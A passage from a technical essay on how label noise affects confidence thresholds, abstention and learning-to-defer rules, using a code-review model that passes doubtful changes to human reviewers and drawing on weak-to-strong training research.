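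Later work on conformal prediction supports the more pessimistic view. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) makes no assumption about how the labels go wrong, and finds that standard methods can be too conservative or too liberal, depending on the noise. Even when the noise is uniform and the direction of its effect is known, the size of the effect is still unknown. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that the gap between the promised and actual error grows with the noise rate, and its correction requires knowing that rate. A reviewer who overlooks well-hidden flaws can unintentionally produce labels that have the same effect on calibration as adversarial noise.

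A company that relies on noise being conservative is therefore assuming something about where the reviewer's mistakes fall. It can test that assumption only with true labels for some of the cases the student answers.

### A fixed number of reviews

Suppose instead that people have time to review 100 of every 1,000 changes. The student should then answer the 900 on which it is least likely to be wrong. Franc and colleagues call a score sufficient for this if it ranks cases by their chance of error. Only the order matters, so a confidence squeezed between 0.2 and 0.8 may do as well as one that runs from 0 to 1.

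In the two calibration experiments, the noise affected only the choice of cutoff and left the models' scores unchanged. If the experimenters had fixed the share of questions to answer, the results would therefore have been the same at every noise level. Qwen3-4B's error rate fell from 7.0% to 0.2% only because the model answered fewer questions.

Abstaining models are often compared at different coverage, meaning that they answer different shares of the questions. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. These figures don't show which model is better at abstaining, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only its most confident 5%. They therefore compare error rates at the same coverage.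 Salem and colleagues also matched coverage. In most of their tests, a single cutoff tuned to answer as many questions as their grouped method protected each group about as well.

Zhang and colleagues also found that models trained to abstain on their own tend to settle at one answer rate. When they retrained one such model with different rewards for abstaining, its answer rate barely changed. A cutoff on a separate confidence score is easier to adjust if the number of available reviewers changes from week to week, or if the company later learns its labels were worse than it thought.

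### When the order of confidence survives the noise

Noise in the training labels raises a different problem because it changes the student's scores. Here "confidence" means the larger of q and 1 − q, and the company needs it to rank changes in the same order as the larger of p and 1 − p. This is a stricter requirement than preserving the order of p, because the ranking must also show whether a probably harmful change is more or less certain than a probably harmless one.

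Symmetric noise with flip rate f multiplies the distance between each case's probability p and one half by 1 − 2f. If f is the same for every case, all distances shrink in proportion and the cases keep their order. If f varies, the order is still guaranteed as long as f depends only on p's distance from one half and never rises with it, because the more certain cases then start further from one half and their distances shrink by no greater a proportion.

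Noise can change the order of confidence even if the reviewer's error rate falls as p moves away from the middle on each side. Suppose the reviewer gets 20% of changes wrong when p is 0.9 and 5% wrong when p is 0.15, with higher rates nearer the middle. This can satisfy the conditions for monotone noise, so the order of p is preserved. But the first change has a noisy posterior of 0.74 and a confidence of 0.74, while the second has a noisy posterior of 0.185 and a confidence of 0.815. The first change therefore goes to review sooner, even though the student's answer on it is more reliable (90% against 85%).

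Class-conditional noise changes how cases rank by confidence, but not how they rank by p. For the earlier reviewer, who misses 30% of positives and falsely flags 5% of negatives, q = 0.05 + 0.65p.

| Clean posterior p | Clean confidence | Noisy posterior q | Noisy confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.635 | 0.635 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Suppose there are 100 changes of each kind and the company has time to review only 100. It should review those with p = 0.2 and let the student answer the others, which leaves about 10 errors. If it chooses by the student's confidence instead, it reviews the wrong group and leaves about 20 errors.

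The review list also puts the wrong changes at the top. The student is least confident where q is one half, which for this reviewer means a p of about 0.69. A change that is 50% likely to be harmful gets a confidence of 0.625, the same as one that is 88% likely to be harmful. Franc and colleagues show that for any classifier, good or bad, the right order is by the chance that its answer is wrong. The student calls a change with p = 0.6 harmless and is wrong 60% of the time. It calls a change with p = 0.75 harmful and is wrong 25% of the time. The first should therefore be reviewed before the second, but the student's confidences are 0.56 and about 0.54, which reverses the order.

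Ranking changes correctly takes less information about the noise than correcting a cutoff. With class-conditional noise, the distance of p from 0.5 is proportional to the distance of q from the cutoff that corresponds to p = 0.5, and that cutoff depends only on the difference between the two error rates. A company that knows the difference can rank changes by the distance of q from this cutoff and choose each answer by which side q falls on. For this reviewer the cutoff is 0.375, and the changes in the table are 0.26 and 0.195 away from it, which is the right order. Setting the cutoffs for a reject cost of 0.1 requires both error rates.

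Training a second model to predict the student's mistakes doesn't avoid the problem. Franc and colleagues propose learning the order for any classifier by fitting a model to the classifier's loss on labelled examples. If the labels have symmetric noise, that model would learn the chance that the student disagrees with the reviewer, which is f + (1 − 2f)e, where f is the reviewer's error rate and e is the student's. A change on which the student is wrong 2% of the time and the reviewer 30% would score about 0.31, while one on which the student is wrong 20% of the time and the reviewer 5% would score 0.23. The company would use its reviews on changes the reviewer often mislabels, even where the student is nearly always right.

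Checking how confidence orders the answers on held-out noisy labels gives a usable result only in favourable cases. The order is usually measured by the AUC, the probability that a correct answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) separates grading errors that are independent of the confidence from those that are correlated with it. Independent errors pull the measured AUC towards one half. If the student is wrong 10% of the time and the grader flips 10% of the verdicts at random, a true AUC of 0.9 is measured as about 0.70. Under independent errors, if two confidence scores rank the same student's answers, the better one still has the higher measured AUC.

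Correlated errors can change which confidence score ranks highest. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) finds that widely used automatic graders disagree substantially about which answers are correct, and that choosing the right grader can move a particular confidence method up the rankings. The distortion grows with the share of cases that the grader gets systematically wrong. For example, if both the grader and the confidence score favour long answers, the score will seem to rank the student's mistakes correctly when it is partly ranking answers by length.

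## Deciding when to hand a case to a human

When the student abstains, a person has to answer the case, and that person can also be wrong. A company that defers cases therefore needs to know how the student compares with that person, as well as how uncertain the student is, and it has to use labels to make the comparison.

### Comparing the human with the student

Suppose the company can send a change to a security specialist who had no part in labelling the training data. Let s be the probability that the student's answer on the change is right, and let h be the probability that the specialist's answer is right. A wrong answer costs 1, whoever gives it, and asking the specialist costs a further c. Keeping the change costs 1 − s on average, and deferring it costs 1 − h + c. Deferring is cheaper when

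h − s > c

The difference h − s is the human's advantage on that change. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proved the rule for c = 0 and noted that each query can also have a cost. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proved it with the cost included. That paper studied cascades, in which a small model passes some cases to a larger one, but the proof is the same if the second decider is a person. It also showed that a limit on the share of deferred cases is equivalent to some value of c. So if the specialist can read only 100 changes, they should get the 100 on which their advantage is largest.

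A specialist who saw only what the student sees could not be more accurate than the Bayes classifier, which is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. But Mozannar and Sontag let the human have information that the model lacks. In code review, the specialist can open the rest of the repository or ask the developer what the change is for, so h can be close to 1 even where p is close to one half.

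### Why a cutoff on confidence is a different rule

A cutoff on the student's confidence uses an estimate of s and ignores h. In the next table, asking the specialist costs 0.05.

| Kind of change | Student is right | Specialist is right | Advantage | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual cryptography | 60% | 62% | 0.02 | Keep |
| Access rules that follow company policy | 85% | 98% | 0.13 | Defer |

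If the company defers every case below a confidence of 0.7, the specialist gets only the cryptography cases, where they hardly help. Raising the cutoff to 0.9 adds the access-rule cases but still includes the cryptography, so no cutoff sends the specialist only the access-rule cases.

Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that a confidence cutoff gives the best possible trade-off if sorting cases by s puts them in the same order as sorting them by s − h. The two orders match when the human is equally reliable on every case. Chow's rule for abstaining covers the special case in which the human is never wrong.

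They tested a case where the condition fails. The first model was trained on all 1,000 categories of the ImageNet image collection. The second, larger model was trained on every dog image but only 4% or 2% of the others. The confidence cutoff sent the second model non-dog images, on which it was often worse than the first. Comparing the two models' confidences gave clearly better results than the cutoff. When the second model was trained on all the images, the comparison was only slightly better.

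The second decider's confidence can also be misleading. Jitkrittum and colleagues found that a model trained only on dogs was often highly confident about images with no dog in them. They therefore recommend learning the advantage from a record of which decider was right in past cases. They score each case +1 if only the second decider was right, −1 if only the first was, and 0 otherwise, then train a small network to predict the score. The average score for a kind of case is the advantage h − s.

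Researchers disagree about whether a model should be trained to complement the human who takes its deferred cases. Mozannar and Sontag describe a model that can only separate classes with a straight line, and a human who is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases. A model trained on all the cases fits neither group well, while one trained together with the deferral rule can leave the larger group to the human and learn the smaller one. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, object that such a model performs worst on the cases it is trained to defer, which is a problem when the human is unavailable and the model has to handle them itself.

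### What symmetric noise does to the comparison

Whichever method the company uses, it has to know who was right on past cases. Suppose it checks both the student and the specialist against labels from its usual reviewer, whose flip rate on a kind of change is f. Suppose also that, on a given kind of change, the reviewer is no more likely to err when the specialist does. The arithmetic is then the same as for a measured error rate. The specialist matches the recorded label with probability f + (1 − 2f)h and, under symmetric noise, the student matches it with probability f + (1 − 2f)s. When we subtract one from the other, the first f cancels:

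measured advantage = (1 − 2f)(h − s)

The factor 1 − 2f is positive, so the measured advantage has the same sign as the true one. If asking the specialist is free, the company should defer whenever the advantage is positive, and it can decide correctly on every change using noisy labels, even if f varies between changes. This rule is a second exception, alongside the threshold of one half.

When asking a human has a cost, noisy labels can make a company defer too rarely. Suppose the flip rate is 0.2, the human's true advantage over the model is 0.10 and asking costs 0.08. The company should defer, but it measures an advantage of only 0.06, so it doesn't. In general, if the flip rate is f and asking costs c, a company that compares the measured advantage with c defers only when the true advantage exceeds c/(1 − 2f).

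| Flip rate | Measured advantage when the true one is 0.10 | True advantage needed for deferral at c = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.40 |

A company that doesn't know the flip rate can't work it out from these records. Suppose 100 changes look the same to the student, which labels them all harmless. The reviewer has recorded 26 as harmful and the specialist labels 10 harmful, with 8 changes on both lists. The records would fit exactly if the reviewer were always right, but also if the specialist were always right and the reviewer got one in five harmful changes and one in five harmless ones wrong.

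| Who is always right | Truly harmful | Cost of keeping all 100 | Cost of deferring all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer | 26 | 26 | 20 + 8 = 28 |
| The specialist | 10 | 10 | 0 + 8 = 8 |

The company should keep the changes in the first case and defer them in the second. Because noise only shrinks the advantage, a measured advantage above c means the true one is above c too. A measured advantage below zero means the student is better. Only changes with a measured advantage between 0 and c are in doubt, and the company will defer too few of them.

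When the number of reviews is limited, differences in flip rate may send the specialist the wrong changes. If every change has the same flip rate, all the measured advantages shrink in proportion and their order stays the same. If the rates differ, the order can change. An advantage of 0.30 on changes with a flip rate of 0.4 measures as 0.06, while an advantage of 0.10 on changes with a flip rate of 0.05 measures as 0.09, so the specialist would get the second kind first. Noise lowers the ranking of the changes that the reviewer finds hardest to label, which are often the ones for which a company would hire a specialist.

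The zero-cost exception also holds only when the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. Suppose the student always calls a kind of change harmless, the specialist always calls it harmful, and a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Deferring is then the same as flagging, and it is right when p exceeds 0.1. If q is 0.2, we can't determine from noisy labels whether p exceeds 0.1.

Unequal flip rates can even make the student appear more accurate than a specialist who is right more often. The earlier reviewer misses 30% of harmful changes and falsely flags 5% of harmless ones, so a change with a 60% chance of being harmful (p = 0.6) has a 44% chance of being labeled harmful (q = 0.44), and the student calls it harmless. A specialist who calls it harmful is right 60% of the time and the student 40%, but measured against the recorded labels, the specialist scores 44% and the student 56%.

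### Cascades trained on noisy labels

Jitkrittum and colleagues tested deferral with noisy labels on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. They gave random labels to all the training images in 0, 10 or 25 of the classes, then trained a small network and a somewhat larger one on the result. They compared a confidence cutoff with deferral rules that small networks learned from 5,000 held-out images. With label noise, the learned rules were more accurate than the cutoff over a wide range of deferral rates. The first model had low confidence on the noisy classes, so the cutoff sent those images to the second model, which was no better at them. The learned rules left such images with the first model and deferred others instead. A cascade of three models gave the same result.

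They repeated the comparison on a version of Mini-ImageNet with a 60% rate of real labelling errors, using two networks that differed only in width. The rule trained on the +1, 0 and −1 scores again did clearly better than the cutoff.

These experiments show that low confidence can be a poor reason to defer when labels are noisy, but not that the learned rule would be right for deferring to a human. In their theoretical account, Jitkrittum and colleagues count the noisy label as the correct answer, so on an image with a random label each model is right one time in 100 and neither has an advantage. With many classes, replacing a share v of the labels with random draws multiplies any measured advantage by 1 − v. If every label is random (v = 1), even a person who always knows the answer has no measured advantage.

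It was reasonable not to pass these images to the second model in the cascade, because it had learned from the same random labels and had nothing to add. (Jitkrittum and colleagues say the training labels were noisy but not whether the test labels were too. Both models would probably do badly on these classes either way.) A specialist who can recognise the images would add a great deal, but a rule that learned from the noisy labels would still not pass them on, so the specialist would never see the cases on which the student had learned nothing.

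### When the reviewer also supplied the labels

In many companies, the reviewer who receives the student's doubtful cases is also the person whose past verdicts were used to train it. The discussion so far has assumed that these are different people.

Measured against their own labels, the reviewer is always right. The student is "right" when it agrees with them, so the measured advantage is simply the rate at which the student and the reviewer disagree. On a two-way question, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, which gives

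true advantage = (only the reviewer is right) − (only the student is right)

measured advantage = (only the reviewer is right) + (only the student is right)

Every case where the student is right and the reviewer is wrong counts in favour of deferral, when it should count against it. The next table gives an example with two kinds of change, both of which the student calls harmless. The reviewer does well on the routine changes because they can see code that the student can't.

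| Kind of change | p | Reviewer's flip rate | Student is right | Reviewer is right | True advantage | Measured advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intricate | 0.05 | 0.20 | 95% | 80% | −0.15 | 0.23 |
| Routine | 0.15 | 0.02 | 85% | 98% | 0.13 | 0.164 |

Suppose there are 100 routine changes and 100 intricate ones, and the reviewer has time for 100. If the reviewer took the routine ones, about 7 of the 200 answers would be wrong. Deferring by measured advantage would give the reviewer the intricate ones, and about 35 answers would be wrong. With no deferral, the student would get about 20 wrong.

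The zero-cost exception fails here because the reviewer's answer is also the label, so their errors are not independent. At q = 0.2, the reviewer's measured advantage is 0.2 under both explanations used throughout, but the true advantage differs. If the reviewer is perfect, the student calls these changes harmless and is wrong on a fifth of them, so the true advantage is 0.2. If the changes are clear-cut, the student is always right and the reviewer is wrong on a fifth, so the true advantage is −0.2.

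The elaborate rule also reduces to the simple one. An ideal student gives the reviewer's more common verdict, so the student and reviewer disagree with a probability equal to the smaller of q and 1 − q. Deferring when this probability exceeds c is the same as deferring when the student's confidence is below 1 − c. A company that trains a deferral rule on its reviewer's own labels therefore gets a confidence cutoff that contains no information about where the reviewer is reliable.

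Mozannar and Sontag's training method produces a more extreme result. It adds a "defer" output to the student and rewards that output whenever the reviewer's answer matches the label. At the optimum, this output gets a share of m/(1 + m), where m is the probability of a match. If the labels are the reviewer's own, m is 1 and "defer" gets one half. "Harmful" and "harmless" split the other half, so neither can exceed "defer", and the student defers every case. Adding a penalty for each query prevents this, but then the penalty alone determines how many cases the reviewer sees.

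The problem grows as the student gets better than its supervisor, which is the aim of weak-to-strong training. In the earlier illustration, the supervisor gets 60% of answers right and the student 75%. If each question has two possible answers and they disagree on 25% of the questions, then the student alone is right on 20% of all questions and the supervisor alone is right on 5%. If the company could defer exactly those disagreements to the supervisor, accuracy would fall from 75% to 60%.

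### Repeated labels and shared misconceptions

A second verdict on the same change can help, because the company can treat one verdict as the label and the other as the human's answer. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent, two verdicts on an intricate change agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while the student agrees with a single verdict 77% of the time. The human's measured advantage is now −0.09 (0.68 − 0.77), which is the true advantage of −0.15 multiplied by 0.6. For routine changes it is about 0.125. The sign and the order are therefore both right, and the zero-cost exception applies again.

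The two verdicts must be independent, because a reviewer who remembers their first answer or sees it on the screen will repeat it. A fresh verdict can differ considerably from the first, as it did when METR's maintainers reviewed merged changes again.

Repetition doesn't help with a mistake that reviewers would make every time. Suppose all of a company's reviewers believe that an unsafe encryption setting is safe. They all get the same 25 of 100 changes wrong, and the student learns to give the same answers. Because the student and reviewers agree on all 100, the reviewers' measured advantage is zero and the company has no reason to defer anything. An outside specialist who answered all 100 correctly would match only 75 of the labels and seem much worse than the student, so the company would learn not to send these changes to the one person who could catch the flaw.

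If the student somehow avoided the misconception, it would do no better by this measure. If it gets the 25 changes right but makes 10 mistakes elsewhere, it agrees with the reviewers on 65 changes. They agree with each other on all 100, so their measured advantage is 0.35. Their true advantage is −0.15, because they are right on 75 changes and the student is right on 90.

In *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts*, Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) designed a deferral method for data with several noisy labels per case and no clean ones. They note that with a single noisy label per case, the true labels may not be identifiable. They merge the experts' labels with a model's predictions into a consensus label, drop cases where the consensus is doubtful, and treat the remaining consensus labels as true. The system can then answer alone, defer to a chosen expert, or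 combine its answer with that expert's. They also set a minimum share of cases that the model must answer alone, because experts are usually more accurate than the model and they expect training would otherwise send almost everything to the humans. Scoring the experts against a consensus that includes their own votes would also favour sending cases to humans.

One of their tests used pathology images labelled by real pathologists. They scored each method by its accuracy averaged over different shares of cases left to the model. With two pathologists, who were 88% and 91% accurate, their method scored 84.8 and the best of five earlier methods scored 83.0. Adding a third pathologist, who was 99% accurate, raised the scores to 88.9 and 87.9. The gap was wider on CIFAR-100, at 88.9 against 81.2, with three simulated experts who each knew different groups of classes. Such experts favour a consensus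 method because one knows classes that another doesn't. None of these tests measures how the methods perform when the experts make the same mistake.

### Learning from few expert answers

Most deferral methods need every expert's answer to every training case, which few organisations have. Alves and colleagues worked with one expert answer per case. They trained one model to predict the true label and another to predict whether a given expert would be right, then assigned cases to minimise the total cost without exceeding any expert's workload limit. In simulated fraud reviews with nine synthetic analysts, this lowered the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average. The second model learns from examples of analysts being right and wrong, so it needs the true label as well as the analyst's answer. If a company has only one verdict on each change and uses it as the label, every training example for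 the second model will be marked "right".

Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, asked how few answers from each expert would be enough to train a deferral system. They simulated ten experts. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of image, each expert was always right on eight classes and always wrong on the other two. A model was trained on a small sample of each expert's answers to predict which other images that expert would get right, and the deferral system was trained on these predictions. With 100 answers per expert, the two best versions reached 88.8% and 89.1% accuracy, compared with 76.3% for the student alone and about 82% for the experts alone. On traffic signs, with 86 answers per expert, the best versions reached 92.9%, compared with 74.8% for the student and 86.9% for the experts.

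Ramgolam and colleagues had the true label of every training image but only a small number of expert answers. They warn that noise in the small starting sample can do disproportionate damage. Their method assumes that an expert is consistently right or consistently wrong on similar cases, and a few random mistakes among 50 or 100 answers can hide that pattern.

They also varied how good the experts were. When each expert knew only two of the ten classes, every version of the system was 0.9 to 12.3 percentage points less accurate than the student alone. When each knew five, the two versions that took a summary of the individual expert's past answers as input gained more than 4 points. The other two lost about 4, although one of them had been fine-tuned on each expert's answers. So deferring to weak experts can lower accuracy even when the system learns from true labels. A company whose reviewer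 is weaker than its student would also have to detect this using labels on which the reviewer appears perfect.

Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, studied a system that learns while in use. After each case it receives not the true label but only whether the answer it chose, its own or an expert's, was correct. The available experts and their skills change over time. In a test on 100,000 news stories in four categories, each of three simulated experts at first knew two categories and guessed on the other two. The system mostly consulted experts on stories they could classify, even as their skills changed.

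This arrangement resembles what happens after a company deploys a student, but it assumes that the reports of success and failure are correct. Dang and colleagues point out that judging an expert's reliability requires a consistent source of truth. In code review, the reports might come from later security incidents, but such reports are slow and incomplete. If they come from the reviewer instead, every deferred change will count as a success, and the system will learn to defer more changes.

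## What a weakly supervised model's confidence measures

Most of the arguments so far assumed an ideal student, whose confidence equals the noisy posterior q(x). A real network's output can differ from both q(x) and the clean posterior p(x), depending on its loss and how long it trained. For the earlier group of changes with p = 0.2, a flip rate of 0.1 and q = 0.26, a network trained on that reviewer's labels might output 0.26, 0.07 or 0.8. A company with a cutoff of 0.1 would treat 0.07 differently from the other two.

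### Why training aims at the noisy posterior

A loss is proper if the true probability of the label gives the lowest expected loss, and strictly proper if no other output does as well. The log loss is strictly proper. If the reviewer records "harmful" with probability q and the student outputs r, the expected loss is

−q log r − (1 − q) log(1 − r)

The slope of the expected log loss with respect to r is −q/r + (1 − q)/(1 − r), which is zero only at r = q. A student that can represent any rule and reaches this optimum on unlimited data therefore outputs q. The clean posterior does not appear in the calculation because the training data contain no clean labels.

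With two classes, the noise model in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (Olmin and Lindsten, 2022) is symmetric, with a flip rate that can vary between cases. Olmin and Lindsten prove that the noisy posterior favours the same class as the clean one but is more uncertain on average. They also prove that it is not calibrated to clean labels. This needs a separate proof because a model can be uncertain and still perfectly calibrated, as it would be if it gave every case the base rate.

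With two classes, every change with q = 0.8 has a p of at least 0.8, and any label noise makes p higher. If half of these changes have a flip rate of 0 and half have a flip rate of 0.1, their clean posteriors are 0.8 and 0.875, so about 84% are harmful. An ideal student outputs 0.8 for all of them, which is exactly right for the reviewer's labels but too low for the clean labels.

In an example with artificial data, Olmin and Lindsten flipped 20% of the training labels and stopped training early. The network's accuracy on clean labels was 98.4%, compared with 99.2% without noise, but its probabilities became clearly less certain. Judged by accuracy alone, the noise would have seemed almost harmless.

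The noise-robust losses discussed earlier, whose penalties add up to a constant, do not give useful probabilities either. Olmin and Lindsten see no theoretical reason to prefer those losses under this kind of noise, since the log loss also preserves accuracy in the limit.

### Memorised labels and early stopping

With limited data, a large network can fit each recorded label separately. It can then output nearly 1 for a harmless training change that the reviewer flagged by mistake, and nearly 0 for a similar change that the reviewer passed. Olmin and Lindsten suggest that during training the network first approaches the unlimited-data optimum, then moves away from it as it overfits.

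They trained small networks on images of handwritten digits with label noise rates of 0, 30% and 50%. With the log loss, the networks fitted nearly all the training labels, including the wrong ones, within 500 passes through the data, and their accuracy on clean test images fell as training continued. With the mean absolute error, one of the constant-sum losses, accuracy on clean images stayed high. But when they started from the weights of the networks that had memorised the labels, training with the mean absolute error also led to overfitting, and the loss reached a lower value than before. The networks that had seemed robust had therefore got stuck before reaching the best fit to the noisy labels.

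Stopping early limits memorisation, but it does not guarantee that the output is close to q, let alone p. Choosing when to stop also requires labels. On language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that stopping at the best accuracy on true labels, which they call "cheating", recovered about 15 percentage points more of the performance gap than training to the end, and about 10 points more than stopping based on the weak labels.

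In tests on predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, some student models began to lose accuracy before they had finished a single pass through the data, so they could not have been memorising repeated examples. They were more likely learning the supervisor's pattern of mistakes, which would also affect their confidence on new cases.

### What the confidence loss does

The training term that Burns and colleagues added to raise the student's confidence changes the number that the student learns to output. For each case, it mixes the weak label w with the student's own answer h, which is 1 or 0:

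target = (1 − α)w + αh

Over the first fifth of training, the weight α rises from zero to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others. The next table gives the targets at α = 0.75, with "harmful" as the positive answer.

| Weak label w | Target if the student answers "harmful" | Target if the student answers "harmless" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.775 | 0.025 |
| 0.26 | 0.815 | 0.065 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
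| 0.9 | 0.975 | 0.225 |

No target lies between 0.25 and 0.75, so a student that fits them cannot express serious doubt. The changes with p = 0.2 and q = 0.26 get an average target of 0.065 if the student answers "harmless". A company with a cutoff of 0.1 would pass them, although one in five is harmful. Symmetric noise makes an ideal student's low confidences too high, which errs on the side of caution, but this loss removes that protection.

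Burns and colleagues set the cutoff for the answer h so that exactly half of the cases in each training batch exceed it, rather than fixing it at one half. That suited their language tasks, where they had roughly balanced the classes. They say that unbalanced data would need a share computed from the weak model's predictions. If 5% of a company's changes were harmful, the original rule would push the student towards answering "harmful" on half of all changes. If the company instead used the share its reviewer flags, and the reviewer missed 30% of harmful changes but raised no false alarms, the share would be 3.5% instead of 5%. Burns and colleagues also report poor results from confidence losses on highly unbalanced data.

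### When the supervisor is a model

A fixed model always gives the same answer to the same input, so if its yes-or-no answers are the labels and the student can tell all inputs apart, q(x) is always 0 or 1. Suppose the supervisor labels every change of one kind harmless, though 20% of those changes are harmful. Its miss rate on that kind is 100% and its false-alarm rate is zero, so the noise is not symmetric. If the input determines the true answer, the flip rate on each case is either 0 or 1, and the one-half theorem applies only if the supervisor makes no mistakes.

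On their language tasks, Burns and colleagues instead used the weak model's probabilities as labels. The log loss is then lowest when the student outputs the supervisor's confidence. They found that the weak labels were typically well calibrated, which is plausible since they had trained the supervisors on true answers. But a calibrated supervisor's confidence may still be far from p. For example, it could be 0.5 on each of 100 changes, even though anyone who understands the code can see that 50 are harmful and 50 are safe.

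Burns and colleagues expect that a student trained on unlimited data, with no added loss term, would imitate its supervisor perfectly and recover none of the performance gap. A student can only beat its supervisor by giving different answers, and the theory of proper losses does not predict how its probabilities change when it does.

### How calibration passes from teacher to student

Yao and colleagues analysed both accuracy and calibration in weak-to-strong training. They measure the disagreement D between teacher and student by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, weighted by the teacher's. They measure each model's error by its divergence from the truth, and their bound is

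|student's error − teacher's error| ≤ C√D

The constant C depends on the smallest probability the models output. If that is 0.01, C is about 650, but neither error can exceed about 4.6. The bound is therefore informative only when the student's outputs match its teacher's almost exactly, and in that case it limits how much the student can improve as tightly as how much it can get worse.

Their definition of calibration error uses true labels. For each class, it takes the gap between the model's probability and the actual frequency of that class among cases given the same probability. It averages these gaps over the cases and adds up the classes. With two classes, the result is twice the expected calibration error (ECE), the usual measure. The theorem states that

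|student's calibration error − teacher's calibration error| ≤ 2√(1 − e^(−D))

The proof, however, uses each case's own clean posterior, p, in place of the frequency among cases with the same confidence. It therefore bounds the model's average distance from p, and the bound can fail for calibration error as the paper defines it. Suppose a teacher gives 0.5 to every change, and half have p = 0.9 and half p = 0.1. The teacher is perfectly calibrated. If a student gives 0.501 to the riskier half and 0.499 to the rest, the bound allows its calibration error to differ from the teacher's by about 0.003. But 90% of the changes at 0.501 are harmful, and the student's calibration error is about 0.8.

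The proof is useful for setting thresholds because it bounds the student's average distance from p. If a teacher's probabilities are 0.2 away from p on average and the student stays within 0.1 of the teacher, the student's average distance from p is between 0.1 and 0.3. A company can use this bound only if it knows how far the teacher is from p, which it can't learn from noisy labels.

Yao and colleagues tested the theory by having models predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred as less harmful. They used four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models of up to 1 billion parameters. They trained the teachers on one set of 4,000 pairs with true labels, trained the students on another set labeled with the teachers' probabilities, and tested on a third. They treated the recorded preferences as the truth, and in that sense they measured calibration on clean labels.

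Larger teachers produced more accurate students, but the larger students tended to have a higher ECE. As the teacher's size increased, the student's ECE fell and then rose again. The smallest models, trained on true labels, did well as teachers on calibration:

| Teacher | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.45% | 0.049 |
| GPT-2-Base | 90.95% | 0.042 |

Students of these two teachers imitated them more closely when trained for longer. The students' accuracy and ECE both fell, and GPT-2-XL became less accurate than its teacher, GPT-2-Base. Imitation improved calibration here because the teachers were well calibrated. The experiment did not test a teacher that is confidently wrong about one kind of case.

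### Systematic errors on one kind of case

The one-half theorem requires a flip rate below one half on every case. A low average flip rate is not enough. Take the earlier misconception that an unsafe encryption setting is safe. Suppose changes that use the setting are harmful 95% of the time, and the reviewer gives the wrong answer on 90% of them, harmful and harmless alike. The noisy posterior is

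0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14

Ordinary changes that are harmful 5% of the time, with a flip rate of 10%, also have a noisy posterior of 0.14. The ideal student therefore assigns the same confidence to these changes and the encryption changes, and classifies both as harmless. If the encryption changes make up 2% of the total and the flip rate is 10% elsewhere, the average flip rate is only 11.6%.

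More generally, replacing p by 1 − p and f by 1 − f leaves q unchanged. If a company allows for flip rates above one half, a q of 0.14 means p is at most 0.14 or at least 0.86. Very low confidence then no longer shows that a change is safe, and the data do not identify even the one-half set.

### Whether the student corrects its supervisor

A student model that has already learned how encryption works might not reproduce the reviewer's mistake. Burns and colleagues found some evidence for this. Their larger students agreed with the supervisor's errors less often than smaller students did, though this depended on how easily the student could predict the errors.

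In one test, the student had a fixed set of features and the supervisor had only some of them, so the student could copy the supervisor perfectly. The student then gained little over its supervisor. When the supervisor's errors were replaced with the same number of random flips, the student became much more accurate than its labels. In a more extreme test, each question included an added sentence stating the weak model's answer. Ordinary training then recovered 0.2% of the performance gap on average, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. Training with the confidence loss recovered 4.6%, compared with about 80% on the original tasks.

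Random errors are therefore a poor stand-in for shared misconceptions. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may be very good at imitating people, which would make human errors easier to learn than the weak models' errors were in most of their tests.

The theory is consistent with this. Yao and colleagues prove that, in regression, the student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the amount they disagree. The proof assumes that the student's possible functions form a convex set (any blend of two of them is also available) and that one of them is exactly right. If the student can also reproduce the teacher exactly, the disagreement is zero and the result does not guarantee any improvement. The student improves on the teacher only to the extent that it can represent the truth but not the teacher's mistakes.

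Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion under different assumptions. They treat a strong model as a mixture of ways of answering, which they call latent concepts, and assume that good training would change only the weight of each. The supervisor's labels contain some information about the right weights, but also the supervisor's bias. In the regression version, they prove that training on these labels leaves an error that more data does not remove.

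They also analyse label refinement, in which the strong model reads some of the supervisor's labelled examples and writes new labels to train on. Suppose the model can answer like a careful security reviewer, who flags the encryption change 90% of the time, or like a hurried one, who flags it 10% of the time. The right answer is the careful one. If the examples lead the model to give the careful reviewer a weight of 70%, it will label the change "harmful" with probability

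0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

That is above 0.5, so the yes-or-no answer is correct, but it is far from 0.9. If the careful reviewer has a weight of only 40%, the result is 0.42 and the yes-or-no answer is wrong too.

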